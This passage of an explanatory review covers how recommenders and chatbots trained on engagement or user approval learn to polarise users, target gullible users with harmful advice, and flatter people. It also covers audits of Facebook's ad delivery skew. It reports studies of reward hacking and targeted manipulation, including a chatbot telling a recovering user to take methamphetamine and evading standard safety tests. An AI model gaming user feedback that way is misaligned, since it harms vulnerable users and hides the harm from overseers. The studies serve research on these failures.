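With left-wing users, the trained policy showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of a session, and the clicks revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked them. For the rest of the session it showed mainly left-wing articles to a user who was now more left-wing. The policy did the reverse with right-wing users. The simulator has no polarisation rule for centrists, and the policy showed the centrist user what that user already preferred.

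Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the trained policy for 10,000 sessions with each user and plotted how often it chose each source at each step. All sessions began with the same blank record, and the users differed only in their starting opinions, so the differences between the plots show that the policy responds to opinions, which it can do only through clicks. The unpopular articles in the second quarter are the evidence of tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans inferred tampering from the plots instead of training the comparison policy in their definition, but the inference is strong because, if opinions were fixed, showing right-wing articles to someone who had already revealed left-wing opinions would only lose clicks.

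The three phases also appeared with users outside the training set, such as one who clicked on half of all left-wing articles and 5% of the rest. So the policy had learned a general method and not just five profiles.

A much simpler policy earned similar rewards. It picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then always chose the one with the best click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that repeated training runs still converged on tampering when it was barely needed. But the comparison is imperfect, because the simple policy also polarised users by accident and then benefited from it. About a third of its ten random articles came from the opposing source.

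### Training that hides the incentive, or reveals it

Tampering sacrifices clicks now for clicks later, but training a recommender to optimize only for the next click can fail to prevent it, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. A news recommender can cause it by changing what its users like, or by driving away the users whose clicks are hardest to predict. Losing those users makes the average prediction more accurate without changing anyone's preferences.

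In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden if the learner cannot pick it up through the training method, and revealed if the learner would pick it up given enough capacity and experience. Short-sighted training is supposed to hide the incentive to influence users.

The test was a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's payoff by one point. Constant cooperation averages 0 points per round, and constant defection averages −0.5. A learner that counts only the current round should defect, and ordinary short-sighted learners almost always did.

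Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still valued only the current round's reward, but large populations often ended up cooperating, because learners that had cooperated the round before received the extra point, scored well and were copied. Even without this selection step, a short-sighted Q-learner cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its last action, so cooperation tended to coincide with high rewards.

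By the same logic, a platform that trains its ranking model on single clicks could still select for influence over users if it tests several versions for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement.

Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news service. The recommender sees each user's type and predicts which article the user will click. Showing an article raises that type's interest in the topic, and how often users return depends on how much the top article interests them. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Compared with other recommenders of the same accuracy, those with population-based training caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

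They also tried a fix called context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. It worked well in the game but not in the news simulation.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. A separate model learns the user's preferences, and the recommender is rewarded for the clicks this model predicts rather than the user's actual clicks. Posts can then no longer affect the reward by changing the user's opinions, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on those opinions. It still has an incentive to find posts with many predicted clicks, so users still get content they like.

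For the strong left user, the model would keep predicting 0.4 clicks for every left-wing article. Showing a right-wing article instead would reduce predicted clicks by 0.3 without increasing them later, so the best policy would be to show 30 left-wing articles.

This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click, without the effect of posts the user has read since. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the platform offered it on its own. A model trained on the whole click log would include the effect of earlier posts. After a session of polarisation, the log would show the strong left user clicking 75% of left-wing articles, and a model retrained on that log would reward the recommender for the change it had caused.

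Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that platforms can meet the condition in practice. People's interests also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. Someone who takes up politics on their own would keep getting few political articles from a system with an outdated model of them. To update the model safely, the platform would have to separate these changes from the ones it caused, which Kasirzadeh and Evans consider an unsolved problem.

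The redesign also leaves the response incentive in place. The recommender still does best by giving left-wing and right-wing users different articles. Those articles may still change people's opinions because, as Krueger and colleagues point out, a system can change people even when it has no incentive to.

### Harmful answers for gullible users

A policy can also exploit a trait without changing it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on the approval of simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). A chatbot writes text instead of ranking existing items, but the researchers note that recommenders usually learn from user reactions in the same way.

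Most of their work used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In the setting that matters most here, users tell a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, smoking or violence. The chatbot also receives notes on each user's age, job, history and character. Training repeats these steps:

1. The current version of the chatbot answers a new batch of users.
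2. A language model takes the user's point of view and rates each answer from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down.
4. A training algorithm makes answers like the approved ones more likely and answers like the disapproved ones less likely.

When all the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging bad habits, it learned to do so within a few rounds. It is unrealistic to assume that all therapy users would behave this way, so Williams and colleagues next divided users into two groups. "Gameable" users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The others were independent and did not rate it well. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful answers while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else, because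 treating each group differently earned it the highest total rating.

Williams and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of almost identical users who differ only in the character traits in their notes. The model trained with 2% gameable users gave a harmful answer only to the gullible user in its pair. In another pair, used with a model trained with 10%, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether a small dose would get him through the week. The chatbot told him to take the drug when his notes included depending too much on its guidance. In the other version, he is willing to examine what his addiction has done to his family, and with traits of that kind the chatbot did not behave harmfully.

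Rewriting the notes intervenes on a signal, so these pairs show that the policy responds to a described trait. Williams and colleagues ran four more experiments, in which half of the users were gameable, to find out whether the policy needed such an explicit description.

| What set gameable users apart | Result |
|---|---|
| No notes, but a fairly revealing first message | The chatbot learned to target them faster than with notes about gullibility |
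| No notes, and a first message with hardly any clues | It struggled when it gave one reply but had no trouble with two |
| Nothing at first, only their reactions during the conversation | 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and 20% of those with others |
| Notes mentioning red objects, where other users' notes mentioned blue ones | It learned to target them faster than with notes about gullibility |

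When the first messages were identical, the chatbot had to infer the trait from behaviour, and it often guessed wrong. Its mistakes probably depend on how common gameable users are. Suppose harmful encouragement gains as much approval from a gameable user as it loses from anyone else. Then it raises expected approval only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of users are gameable, even a slight clue is enough, but if only 2% are, the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. An explicit note can be that informative, but a few sentences of conversation may not be.

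In the colour experiment, the chatbot used favourite colour as an arbitrary proxy for gullibility. An auditor who changed a user's apparent gullibility but not their favourite colour could wrongly conclude that the chatbot treats everyone the same.

The therapy chatbot has a response incentive on gullibility, because gullibility affects the ratings. It has no instrumental control incentive on gullibility, because its one reply can't make the user more gullible. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming instead of tampering for a similar reason. In another of their experiments, the chatbot does have an instrumental control incentive, on the user's actions. Users ask whether to try something risky, and those who try it have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.

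### Why averages miss it

If a chatbot gives harmful answers to every gullible user and to no one else, and 2% of users are gullible, then 2% of its answers are harmful. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of them. Ratings give no better warning. If harmful answers raise gullible users' ratings by five points out of ten, the average for all users goes up by 0.1. (This is a different problem from opposite effects that cancel out, which comes up with matched accounts on X.)

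Standard tests may contain no gullible users. Williams and colleagues ran their models on two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. The chatbot trained with 2% gullible users scored the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total.

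To find the problem, a tester has to compare answers between groups of users or change one trait at a time. Williams and colleagues found that another language model could recognise the harmful therapy answers, but that model needs conversations like those in training, which usually only the developer has.

Some of the measured gap between the two groups may come from the language model used to judge the answers. For milder problems such as overeating and overspending, it counted encouragement as harmful only if the text it was given also showed that the user was gullible. This affects the experiment with identical first messages less, because neither group had notes, and the gap there was still 55 percentage points.

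### Approval from real users

Six months after that paper, a similar training signal caused problems in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback.

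OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before the release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

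This confirms that approval from real users can push a model towards flattery and that aggregate tests can miss it. It doesn't show that the model targeted gullible people. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help reduce answers that please people now and disappoint them later. But in the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the long horizon made it worthwhile to change users, so a longer-term measure could also reward changing them.

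*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports a more controlled test with real users. The researchers trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a heart reaction, then used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot, each answering at least a million prompts. Heart reactions rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the new reward and by 28% with a larger one. The chatbot also became more cheerful and said goodbye more often, because users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version with the larger weight.

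The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues broke the results down by topic, not by type of user, so the results don't show whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so a 28% increase is about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. Either a slight change in everyone's reactions or a large change among a few people could produce that increase.

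Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, did test for different treatment, though again with simulated feedback. They based it on how Democrats and Republicans had answered real surveys, and labelled every training example with the user's party. They then asked each model new questions twice, once for a Democrat and once for a Republican. Mistral-7B gave different answers on about 19–24% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-1.5B on only 3–4%.

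The models ranked in the opposite order in the main experiment, which trained one copy of each model on feedback that was 90% Democratic and another on feedback that was 90% Republican, without party labels. The two Qwen copies disagreed on 41% of questions with a large partisan gap, and the two Mistral copies on 12%. So the same kind of feedback can train one model to treat individual users differently and mainly shift another model's answers for everyone. The party-label experiment used only one training run per model, so the difference between the models could be partly chance.

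### What the simulations assume

One objection is that these researchers built their results into the simulations. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that opposing articles polarise people, and Williams and colleagues specified that the simulated gullible users would be easily convinced. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) lists reliance on assumptions as the general weakness of simulations compared with experiments on live platforms.

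The objection is right that these experiments can't show how many people reward harmful advice or become more partisan after reading opposing views. But nobody programmed the policies to profile users first, to leave centrists alone or to keep harmful answers for gullible users. They learned those behaviours in training, so the experiments support a conditional claim: if some users react this way and the system can identify them, training on their reactions can teach it to treat them differently. The objection also mostly doesn't apply to the comparison by Krueger and colleagues. They acknowledge that their news simulation contains shifts in interests "by construction", but the same shifts were available with and without population-based training, so they can't explain why one method caused more of them.

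Language models can replace hand-written rules for how simulated users react. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender offered only action and horror films to 50 users simulated by a language model. After scrolling through more than 20 pages, the simulated users tended to rate those genres higher. The paper calls for more validation, and the models may simply be reproducing descriptions of human behavior from their training data.

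In one comparison, simulated users' preferences closely matched those of real people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that appealed to 20 simulated people. In sales, the simulated audience preferred the trained Llama model's text to the original model's about 56% of the time. Real people did so in 520 out of 925 comparisons, also 56%. Misleading claims in that model's pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Across all the tasks, nine out of ten combinations of model and type of harm got worse with training. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which decreased. The match with real people covers only average preferences in sales text, so it doesn't show that simulated gullible people react like real ones.

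In the therapy experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct played both the chatbot and the users who rated it, and a model may be unusually good at finding what another copy of itself will approve of. The notes on gullible users, such as "extremely trusting of the chatbot therapist's advice, even when it seems questionable", were also blunter than anything a platform is likely to have. The experiments with fewer clues partly address this second concern, but half the users in all of them were gameable, so the result for populations with 2% gameable users was shown only with explicit notes.

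Williams and colleagues argue that repeating their training with real users would be very expensive and could be unethical. Measuring how people react to manipulation is easier. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) did this with participants in the US, the UK and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. It recorded how often the model used manipulative techniques and whether participants changed their beliefs and their decisions, some of which had real stakes. Researchers could break such results down by participants' traits and use them to build more realistic simulations of gullible users.

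## Facebook's ad tools after demographic inputs were removed

A lawsuit against Facebook gave researchers a rare chance to see what happens when a large platform removes a trait from one of its systems. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and other organisations sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents hide housing ads from legally protected groups. In the March 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to remove age, gender, postcode and several other profile fields from one of its ad tools for housing, credit and job ads. The original version stayed available for other ads, so anyone with an advertising account could compare the two.

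With the original tool, Lookalike Audiences, an advertiser uploads a list of people, such as its customers, and Facebook finds their accounts and builds an audience of other users who share "common qualities" with them. The advertiser sets the audience's size, from 1% to 10% of a country's population. The modified tool, Special Ad Audiences, works the same way but ignores the removed fields, which also include school, relationship status, and religious and political views. It may still use country, region, profession and field of study. Facebook described it as finding people whose online behaviour is similar to that of people on the list.

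### One list, two tools

In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested whether the new tool's audiences were less skewed. They took names from the public voter records of New York and North Carolina, which give each voter's gender, age and address. For the gender test, they made lists of 10,000 New York voters, ranging from all women to all men, and gave every list to both tools. They targeted each resulting audience with the same plain ad for Google's search page and checked Facebook's report on who had seen it. They could use the same ad for both tools because Facebook didn't check whether an ad labelled as housing, credit or employment really was one.

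With the all-female list, women made up 96–97% of the people the ad reached through the old tool and 91.2% through the new one. With the all-male list, men made up over 99% of the old tool's audience and over 95% of the new one's. Audiences from the mixed lists fell in between, and some of the differences between the tools were not statistically significant.

If removing gender as an input had stopped the new tool from responding to it, every list would have led to roughly the same mix of men and women. Even the balanced list led to about 70% men with the old tool, so that mix would not have been 50:50. Sapiezynski and colleagues attribute this skew to advertising prices or to how Facebook later chooses who sees an ad. Both affect the two tools equally.

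The age results look much the same. With either tool, a list of 18- to 24-year-olds produced an audience with an average age of 21.9, and a list of people over 65 produced audiences with average ages between 57 and 63. When the researchers mixed the youngest and oldest voters in different proportions, the average age of both audiences rose with the share of older voters.

Race was harder to measure because Facebook doesn't report it to advertisers. The researchers instead used Facebook's estimates of how many people an ad could reach in a day. They uploaded a reference list of 900,000 white voters in North Carolina, where voter records include race, and built a Lookalike audience from a separate list of 10,000 white voters. Within the state, Facebook estimated that an ad could reach 81,000 people on the reference list and 397,000 in the Lookalike audience. Excluding the reference list from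 the Lookalike audience reduced its estimate to 360,000, a drop of 37,000. The audience therefore contained about 46% of the reachable people on the white reference list (37,000 / 81,000). Comparing this share with the share for a Black reference list shows which group the audience favours. The method also works for party registration.

| Source list | Reference lists | Share in Lookalike audience | Share in Special Ad audience |
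|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Black / white | 61.0% / 16.0% | 62.3% / 12.3% |
| White voters | Black / white | 16.9% / 42.0% | 10.4% / 35.8% |
| Democrats | Democratic / Republican | 51.6% / 31.8% | 42.2% / 25.8% |
| Republicans | Democratic / Republican | 28.1% / 50.0% | 25.0% / 47.0% |

When the source list was made up of Black voters, the new tool selected Black voters at five times the rate of white voters, compared with almost four times for the old tool. The new tool's larger skew was probably due to chance, since in 20 repetitions with fresh lists its racial skew was slightly smaller than the old tool's. These rates cover only people on the voter lists. Most people in the audiences weren't on those lists, so the rates don't show the racial makeup of a whole audience. Their advantage over the gender results is that they describe the audience before any ad has run, so they don't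 depend on how Facebook distributes the ad.

### What the tool still knew

The gender makeup of the audience changed with that of the voters on the list, so the remaining inputs must have contained enough information to infer gender by proxy, as with race in the example of the university that predicts grades. No single input has to be a good proxy. Sapiezynski and colleagues cite earlier research in which features that reveal little on their own reveal a trait in combination.

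Behaviour probably supplied most of that information, given how Facebook described the tool. But the settlement also let the tool use profession and field of study, and men and women are unevenly spread across both, so the experiment doesn't show how much behaviour contributed on its own.

In one of the paper's tests, the researchers played an employer looking for people similar to its current staff. They generated every possible address of two to five letters followed by "@fb.com", about 12.4 million in all, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to accounts, presumably those of its own employees. When they ran a job ad to a Special Ad audience built from these accounts, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the people reached in the first case and 15% in the second. An employer who trusted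 the new tool to be neutral would have advertised mainly to men, many of them young. However, a tool that only looked for software engineers could have produced much of this result without using any data on behaviour.

In all these tests, the source list was already skewed, and the tool did its job of finding similar people. Sapiezynski and colleagues state that they don't think Facebook built the tool wrongly or broke the settlement. The results show that deleting a trait from the inputs doesn't remove it from the data, but not that a system trained on engagement would produce a skewed audience from a balanced one.

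The finding was relevant to a rule that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in August 2019. Under the rule, a company could have defeated some discrimination claims by showing that its model was predictive and that none of the important inputs was a close proxy for a protected trait. If weak proxies can add up to a strong one, a model could meet that standard and still produce the same skew.

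### Ads aimed at everyone

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on ads whose targeting did not favour any group. They targeted some ads at all adults in the United States and others at people whose phone numbers they had generated at random. Any difference in the groups that different ads reached, which researchers call delivery skew, therefore had to come from something other than the advertiser's choice of audience.

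Facebook decides who sees an ad by holding an auction for each free slot. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Apart from including the bid, Facebook scores ads in much the same way that an engagement-trained feed scores posts.

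Under the formula, skew can come from prices or from predictions. In an invented example that leaves out ad quality, the best rival ad is worth 10 cents when shown to a man and 14 cents when shown to a woman, because other advertisers pay more to reach women. An ad with a bid of $5 per click and a predicted click rate of 2.4% for everyone is worth 12 cents, so it wins the slots shown to men and loses those shown to women. With a bid of $6, it would be worth 14.4 cents and win both.

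Suppose two job ads each bid $5 per click. The model predicts that 3% of men and 1.5% of women will click on an ad for a lumber job, and the reverse for a supermarket job. Showing the lumber ad is therefore worth 15 cents for a man and 7.5 cents for a woman, so it reaches only men. The supermarket ad reaches only women. Both ads made the same bid and faced the same rivals, so the difference in their audiences must come from the click predictions.

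To isolate the effect of price, Ali and colleagues ran an identical ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people reached with the smallest budgets and under 45% with the largest. This fits Lambrecht and Tucker's suspicion that women were more expensive to reach. They had proposed that explanation after their ads for careers in science and technology reached more men than women, even though women clicked on them more often.

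The researchers then kept the budget and target audience the same and changed the ad. On average, the audience for a bodybuilding ad was over 75% men, and the audience for a cosmetics ad was over 90% women. When they added the parts of each ad one at a time, the text and headline had little effect on the gender split, but the picture had a large effect. In another run, they swapped the two pictures after about six and a half hours, and the audiences switched within an hour. Men's and women's click rates did not change significantly.

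That suggested Facebook's software was analyzing the picture to predict who would like it before anyone had reacted. To check, the researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but the image file still contained the picture. When the ads targeted all US users, men made up 58% of the audience for the invisible masculine pictures and 44% for the invisible feminine ones. In the phone-number audiences the gap was smaller, 43% against 39%, but still statistically significant. Viewers can't have reacted differently to identical white squares, so the difference must have come from automated processing of the image.

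### Jobs and housing

Most of these ads had no legal importance, so Ali and colleagues also advertised eleven kinds of job. Each job had five ads with different pictures, and all the ads ran at the same time, with the same budget, and targeted the same North Carolina voters. The users who saw the lumber ads were over 90% men and over 70% white. Those who saw the supermarket cashier ads were 85% women, and those who saw the taxi ads were 75% Black. For the janitor ads, the figures were over 65% women and over 75% Black.

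The researchers estimated race from location. They chose white voters from one set of media markets (the regions that share local television stations) and Black voters from another, so Facebook's report on where people saw an ad also indicated their race. About 10% of deliveries fell outside these regions and couldn't be classified.

Each housing ad ran twice, with the regions of the Black and white groups swapped between runs. Without the swap, a local preference, such as for renting in Charlotte, could have looked like a racial difference. An estimated 27% of the users reached by ads for luxury rentals were white, compared with 49% for ads for cheap houses to buy. This gap is evidence of skew because the ads targeted the same audience and had the same budget. An audience that is nearly three-quarters Black is not evidence by itself, because an ordinary ad for Google reached a similar one.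 More of the Black voters on the list may have had active accounts, for example.

These were the researchers' own ads, so the percentages don't describe lumber or housing ads in general. For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) instead recorded the real advertisers' ads that Facebook showed on desktop to 132 paid participants over three months each, and classified more than 32,000 of them. Older participants saw more deceptive ads and more clickbait, and Black participants saw more clickbait. Some demographic differences remained among ads that advertisers had opened to every US adult, which suggests that Facebook's delivery system contributed. But the participants also differed in what they had clicked on before, so the study can't show whether the system responded to their age and race or to their habits.

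### Could prices or interests explain the skew?

The budget test shows that prices explain some of the difference in who sees an ad. But prices can't easily explain why one job ad reaches mostly men and another mostly women, since all the job ads competed for the same people at the same time against the same advertisers.

That argument has a small gap, because an ad that nobody is likely to click competes in every auction as if it had a lower bid. It could therefore lose the more expensive users even if the system did not distinguish between men and women. But raising the budget fiftyfold shifted the share of men by somewhat more than ten percentage points, while the job ads ranged from about 15% men to over 90%. Differences in overall appeal would have to be enormous to produce that range.

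Interests are harder to rule out. Facebook trains its predictions on past behaviour, and men may well have clicked more often on ads like the one for lumber jobs. The white squares show that the skew didn't come from reactions to that particular ad, but the prediction could still have been right. When Ali and colleagues ran ads for lists of the year's best albums, the audience was 80% white for the country music list and 13% white for the hip-hop list. They accept that this could be relevance prediction working as intended. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites a result that forcing equal delivery lowers performance when groups differ in how much they engage, even if the predictions are perfectly accurate.

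None of these experiments measured who would have wanted the jobs, so they can't show how much of the skew matched real interest. They also can't show whether Facebook used a person's declared gender, a guess at it or only that person's earlier clicks. The basic reason, as *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) explains, is that outside auditors see only aggregated reports of who was reached. The totals in those reports could be identical whether the system was following individual behaviour or responding to gender itself. It would be following behaviour if it showed the lumber ad to the few women who had clicked on forestry pages and skipped the men who hadn't, and responding to gender if it skipped women with exactly the same history as the men it reached.

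The advertisers in these experiments had asked to reach everyone, so the skew came from Facebook's delivery system, which chose who saw each ad. Facebook had argued in court that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". Even if the system's predictions were right on average, a woman who would have applied for the lumber job had no way of knowing that she had missed the ad.

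### Adjusting the outcome instead of the inputs

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and immediately settled. The case went beyond the tool that the 2019 settlement changed. According to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the government alleged that the algorithms that determine who receives housing ads relied partly on protected characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022) but paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

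This system compares two sets of numbers for each ad. A group's eligible share is its share of all the ads that Facebook recently showed to the people the advertiser targeted. Its delivered share is its share of the times Facebook showed this particular ad. The variance is the fraction of those showings that would have to move between groups to make the two match:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

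If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience but the ad goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode. While the ad runs, the system repeatedly measures the variance and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to reduce it.

The part of the system that changes the bids receives the latest variance and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the user, but not the user's gender or race. It learns which adjustment is likely to reduce the variance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if this works, the effect is the same as using the traits directly. The system helps to correct a skew using the information that let Special Ad Audiences reproduce one. Meta still needs the traits themselves to measure the groups.

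The settlement allows some ads to be unbalanced. Its target for the end of 2023 was a variance of at most 10% by sex for 91.7% of housing ads and by estimated race for 81%, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (January 2023). The agreement placed Meta under court oversight through June 27, 2026.

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test. They bought ads for hair products, golf, education, insurance and financial services, and ran each ad with and without the housing label that switches the system on. They made 36 paired comparisons, using audiences of North Carolina voters balanced by race and gender.

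Without the system, the variance by race was over 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender variance was mostly under 5% to begin with. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they used the average delivery of the corrected ads instead. Comparing the corrected ads with their own average may make the correction look somewhat better than it is. Even so, the system clearly brought the audiences of very different ads much closer together.

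Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it seems to do much less. Imana and colleagues tested this with the hair product ad, whose audience was 60–65% Black without the system. When they labelled it as a housing ad, the share fell to 43–44%, close to Black users' estimated 42% share of the eligible audience. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55–60%, so the variance was still at least 13%. They tested only one ad this way, but results were similar across three audiences.

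The correction also costs money. For the same budget, ads with the system switched on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product ad, the audience became more balanced, but both groups saw the ad less.

Imana and colleagues also found that the settlement's targets count showings rather than people, so an ad that Facebook showed once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced by gender. The targets also give all sufficiently large ads equal weight, regardless of how many showings each one gets. Using a sample of political ads, the researchers calculated that exempting the largest 19% of ads, as the race target permits, could leave out 79% of all showings. They don't claim that Meta does either of these things.

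As an alternative to one $20 campaign for everyone, the researchers ran four $5 campaigns, one each for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. For the same money, this generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. But it requires knowing each user's race and gender and targeting people by them, which US platforms don't let advertisers do for housing, job or credit ads. The researchers suggest that Meta could split budgets this way itself.

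Corpus and Koenecke tried a version of this with a US state agency that was using Google to advertise help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but some of its 2024 campaigns went disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled male. In early 2025 the researchers divided the budget among separate campaigns, including one designed to reach the many users whose gender Google hadn't guessed. This reduced the skew and cost less than targeting only users with a known label. The original skew may not have come entirely from Google's predictions, because search ads appear only after someone makes a relevant search, and more men than women may have been searching.

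### European rulings on job ads

The campaign group Global Witness found similar patterns in Europe in 2022 and 2023, using ads for real vacancies with gender-neutral pictures and wording. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9% of viewers of ads for jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of viewers of ads for jobs such as preschool teacher. Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

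In February 2025 the Institute found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender. The skew was enough to create a presumption of discrimination, so the complainants didn't have to show whether declared gender, a proxy or ordinary click behaviour had caused it. Meta, which has the internal data, failed to refute the presumption. According to the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute held that Meta has a duty to monitor its advertising algorithm for stereotyping and take measures to neutralise it. Removing an input would not meet that duty if the stereotyping continued.

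In this case gender was still an input. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview, Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann recalls Meta admitting at the hearing that the algorithm used gender, age, interests and location. The ads had also reached some age groups more than others, but the Institute did not find age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

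The French rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025, and gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Meta rejected the ruling in November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

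## Film and music recommenders examined from the inside

Outsiders testing Facebook's ads could see whom an ad reached, but not whether the system had inferred anyone's gender. A researcher with access to a model can look inside it for traits such as gender. Film and music recommenders are convenient for this because public datasets record what people watched or listened to, along with their sex and age.

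### From a history to a vector

A music service may have 100,000 songs, and a listener may have played 200 of them. Two fans of the same genre may have no songs in common, so the system learns little from comparing their raw histories. Recommenders therefore compress each history into a user vector, a list of perhaps 20 to a few hundred numbers, and people with similar tastes get similar vectors.

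*Link Me Baby One More Time* (2024) describes a simple method Spotify uses to represent songs and users as vectors. An algorithm gives each song 80 numbers, placing songs that often appear on the same playlists close together. A user's vector is the average of the vectors of the songs they played over some period. With two numbers per song instead of 80, someone who played three songs at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1) would have the vector (0.75, 0.25).

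An autoencoder learns to compress the list of films a user has rated into a short vector. Its input has one slot for every film, with a 1 if the user has rated the film and a 0 if not. One half of the network, the encoder, turns this input into the vector, and the other half, the decoder, learns to rebuild the input from it. The vector is too short to store every film separately, so the network has to learn which films the same users tend to rate. As a result, the decoder also gives high scores to films that the user hasn't rated but similar users have, and the system recommends these.

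Such a model isn't given the user's sex or age, but the vector may still contain information about them. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, argue that a user vector is roughly a mixture of a few behaviour patterns, such as 70% dog lover and 30% new parent. They extracted patterns like these from the shopping vectors of about 5,000 Americans and had a language model name them. When they used the named patterns to search for new parents and people who had moved house, the top-ranked users had reported the event in a survey 5.3 times as often as average.

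### Reading sex and age from the vector

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a trait from the user vector. The researcher freezes the recommender, trains the probe on users whose trait is known, and tests it on other users. *FedAU2* (2025), for example, trains a probe with one hidden layer of 100 units on 20% of the users and tests how well it predicts the sex or age group of the remaining 80%.

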